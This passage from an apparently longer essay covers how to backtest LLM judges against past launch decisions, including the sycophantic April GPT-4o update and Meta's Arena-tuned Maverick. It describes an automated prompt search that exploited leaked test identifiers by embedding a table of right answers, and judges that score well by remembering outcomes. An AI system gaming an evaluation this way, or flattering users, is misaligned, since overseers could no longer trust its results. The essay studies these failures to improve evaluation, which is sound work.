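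Someone still has to weigh the signals against one another, and more signals produce more false alarms. If five independent checks each flag 5% of good launches, about 23% of good launches will be flagged at least once. The company should therefore decide before the test which flags can block a launch and which only require a review. OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative signals doesn't make this distinction.

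### The spread of human answers

A team can ask a judge to reproduce how people's votes were divided. If 51 of 100 people prefer the first answer in one comparison and 95 of 100 do in another, both comparisons get the same label when only the majority's choice is recorded. A judge that chose the second answer in the close case would get no credit, although nearly half of the voters agreed with it.

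In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish disagreements that reflect real differences in how raters understand a task from those caused by lapses of attention or by arbitrary choices among options that seem reasonable. A judge should reproduce the real differences but not the lapses. A team can tell them apart by asking some raters to judge the same items again, more carefully.

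Keeping the spread of votes also preserves minority objections. If 64 people like a flattering answer and 36 find it false or excessive, the majority label omits the 36 objections. But the spread doesn't correct a bias that most voters share. A judge that gives the flattering answer a 64% chance of winning copies the users' preference more precisely than one that only picks the winner, but a company that launches whichever model has the higher chance would make the same decision with either judge.

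### No human labels

Another approach is to test whether the judge contradicts itself. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduces Sage, a test of 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question, in both orders. Sage measures how often the judge's choice changes with the order, and how many of its choices would have to change to produce a consistent ranking.

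Errors in human votes cannot affect these measures, which seem to be informative. Among the 13 models compared, the more consistent ones were usually also more accurate on two benchmarks with human labels, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. Human consistency was not a high standard to match, since raters contradicted themselves in about a third of pairs on the harder questions.

Consistency is still a poor substitute for being right, because a judge that always chose the more flattering answer would be perfectly consistent. Dooskin found a real case of consistent error. He ran Gemini 3 Flash many times on each test, and in 33 tests every run chose the same page. He could compare 31 of these choices with those from an earlier experiment, and all 31 matched. But the agreement between the 33 choices and the real winners was slightly worse than chance, with a kappa of −0.10.

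Agreement between different judges has the same limitation. In Dooskin's experiments, judges with different models or instructions agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88, but their agreement with the real winners was only about 0.2. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports that its system for improving product strategies ranked first with each of four LLM judges, and treats this agreement as evidence that the evaluation is reliable. Human raters also ranked it first, which is stronger support than agreement among the four judges.

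Sage's correlations probably arise because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A team can reasonably use consistency tests to discard bad judges early, but it needs some outside evidence before it trusts the ones that remain.

### Leaving the case out

Sometimes nobody can establish the right verdict, or the answers are unavailable, as with OpenAI's April test. Leaving the case out is then more honest than inventing a label.

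But omitting every disputed case can give the worse judge the higher score. If the company in the example drops its three overturned launches, the copying judge matches all 17 remaining verdicts, because every launch it got wrong is gone, while the cautious judge matches only 15. A team that leaves cases out should report how many there were and why, and show each judge's answers on them separately if those answers still exist.

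### Matching the target to the error

The best target depends on why the recorded verdict failed.

| What went wrong | What the judge should reproduce |
|---|---|
| People judged a different version from the released one | The votes on each version, as two comparisons |
| A developer published the highest of several scores | Votes cast after the choice, or the results of every variant |
| Users liked something that did not benefit them | Two labels, one for liking and one for the written standard |
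| Standards changed later | The verdict of a stated date, under the standard of that date |

A judge that predicts votes should probably choose the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick over the January 2025 GPT-4o, but GPT-4o over the version of Maverick that Meta released. If it favours Maverick both times, it has missed the difference voters noticed between the two versions. Teams interested in correctness would also need expert labels for both comparisons, since the votes don't show which answers were accurate.

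When a developer has picked the highest of several scores, the team should compare the judge with votes cast after that choice. If only the original score exists, it can first subtract the points that luck probably added.

A test is better when it includes results for every variant, because the judge can try to rank them all. If the variants are equally good, the correct answer is a tie, and a judge that keeps finding a clear winner is reacting to something voters don't care about. A/B tests also call for this caution. OpenAI reportedly tested several versions of its April update and launched the one that stood out, so luck may have exaggerated that version's lead.

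When users prefer one version but another serves them better, the team should ask the judge two questions and count a match only if it answers both correctly. For the April update, the correct answers would be that users preferred the new version and that the March version more closely followed the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy. A judge that gives only one overall preference cannot match both answers, because they favor different versions.

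Asking a judge both which response users liked and which was better is a harder test, so its scores will be lower. A judge that is right 90% of the time on each question will get both right in only 81% of comparisons if its mistakes are independent, and guessing will get both right in 25%. The most useful comparisons are those where the two labels conflict. If users like the better response in 95 of 100 comparisons, a judge that answers both questions by predicting what users like will get both right in those 95 cases. It will get quality wrong in the other 5, which matter most for preventing another April launch.

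For old ratings, the team can give the judge the Model Spec from when the ratings were made and score its verdicts against the old labels, then repeat the test with the current Model Spec and new labels. A judge that fails only the first test may still be suitable for today's launches.

### Judges that already know the outcome

If a judge was trained after May 2025, its training data may include reports that OpenAI withdrew the April update and that Meta had entered a special version of Maverick on Arena. If it recognises the case, it can give the right answer without detecting anything wrong with the model. Researchers call this look-ahead bias, the use of information that was not available at the time of the decision.

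Finance researchers have studied the effect of remembered outcomes most closely, because an LLM that remembers past share prices looks like a skilled investor. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) developed a way to weaken this effect while a model is answering. The correction cut average returns by 67% in the most affected of five models over the period that the training data covered. It barely changed the three larger models' returns in 2025, after the training data ended. Memory distorted the ranking of models less than the size of their returns. Across 11 models, the rank correlation between performance before and after the end of the training data was already 0.78, and the correction raised it to 0.85.

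A team can test directly whether a judge remembers the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that training data often contain both the original news and later articles about what happened next. A model that remembers the outcome will answer confidently about the following day, while one that was never trained on it should decline to answer. To adapt this to judges, the team could ask about each launch without showing any of the answers. If the judge can describe what happened, its verdict on that launch should be scored separately. A much higher score in that group would suggest that memory is helping, although famous failures may also have had more obvious faults.

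Hiding identifying details helps only partly. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes experiments that withhold company names and dates from a model before it trades. A team can similarly remove model names, but the experimental Maverick's emoji-filled answers could still identify it. Rewriting them in a neutral style would remove the feature the team wants the judge to notice.

Another option is a judge whose training ended before the event. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains separate models on text up to different dates, using about 100 billion tokens for each. That is very little by current standards, so such models are probably too weak to judge the best chatbots. OpenAI's fixed November 2024 version of GPT-4o is a more practical candidate while it remains available. But it may favour answers from closely related models, and we could infer little about a newer judge from a good result.

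A newer judge can legitimately use some of what it learned from 2025. If training on accounts of the April update taught it to recognise undeserved praise in general, it may spot the same fault in a new model. Memorising that one particular launch failed wouldn't help it do that. Testing the judge on recent launches that can't be in its training data would distinguish the two.

The cleanest test is to record the judge's prediction before the outcome exists. Li and colleagues at Meta calculated every prediction before the corresponding A/B test began, but they did not fix their analysis plan in advance, so they could still have chosen the analysis after seeing the results. Testing this way is also slow. At OpenAI's rate of about five major GPT-4o updates a year, a team would need four years to collect 20 launches.

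### Rubrics written for famous failures

Someone who knows why the April update failed can easily write instructions that would lead a judge to reject it. A judge told to penalise flattery, emojis and exaggerated enthusiasm would probably reject both the April GPT-4o and the experimental Maverick. But it might accept a model that invents sources in a calm tone, or reject one that is warm for good reasons.

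Automatic searches for better instructions can fail in the same way. In one of Dooskin's experiments, a data leak exposed the test cases' identifiers to the search program, which wrote instructions containing a table of the right answers. An audit found the problem. A person who adjusts a rubric after every miss can produce something similar, though less obvious, without any leak.

The team can write the rubric from a standard that predates the launch, such as the Model Spec of 11 April 2025. If it wants to learn from failures, it should keep some of them for testing, because a rubric that catches only the failures it was written from is unlikely to catch new ones. Suppose the three overturned launches in the example failed because of flattery, invented sources and dangerous medical advice, respectively. The team could write a rubric using only the first two and test it on the third, then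 repeat this, holding back each of the others in turn.

Readers also need to know how much the team adjusted the judge. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend that teams report which models and prompts they tried, whether they changed the criteria after tuning, and why they stopped. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a judge passed on the first attempt or the fiftieth.

### Upheld launches as controls

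A judge that rejects every popular model would be right about all three overturned launches in the example and wrong about the other 17. The backtest therefore needs controls, meaning popular launches that a later review upheld. A launch that drew no complaints is a weaker control, because possibly nobody looked for problems.

The upheld launches used as controls should resemble the overturned ones. If the overturned launches all won their A/B tests by wide margins and the upheld ones won narrowly, a judge could separate them by popularity alone. The team should look for good launches with similar margins, tone and kinds of questions. A model that comforts a grieving user appropriately is a better control for the April update than one that only improved at mathematics.

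A few controls are not enough to show that a judge rarely blocks good models. If it approves all 17 good launches in the example, its true rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as 16%. To bring that limit below 5%, it would have to approve about 60 good launches without rejecting any. Most companies don't have that many major launches, so they would need to include smaller updates. The backtest should also contain candidates that the company was right to reject, or a judge that approves nearly everything could score well.

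Schultzberg points out that if a company launches or rejects changes on the judge's scores alone, it no longer runs A/B tests on those changes. The company then loses evidence it needs to keep checking the judge, which could become less accurate while the remaining tests look normal. He recommends sending a random share of the changes to an A/B test anyway. For faults like the April update's, experts would also have to check the answers in these tests against the written standard, because the A/B results would show only that users still like the answers.
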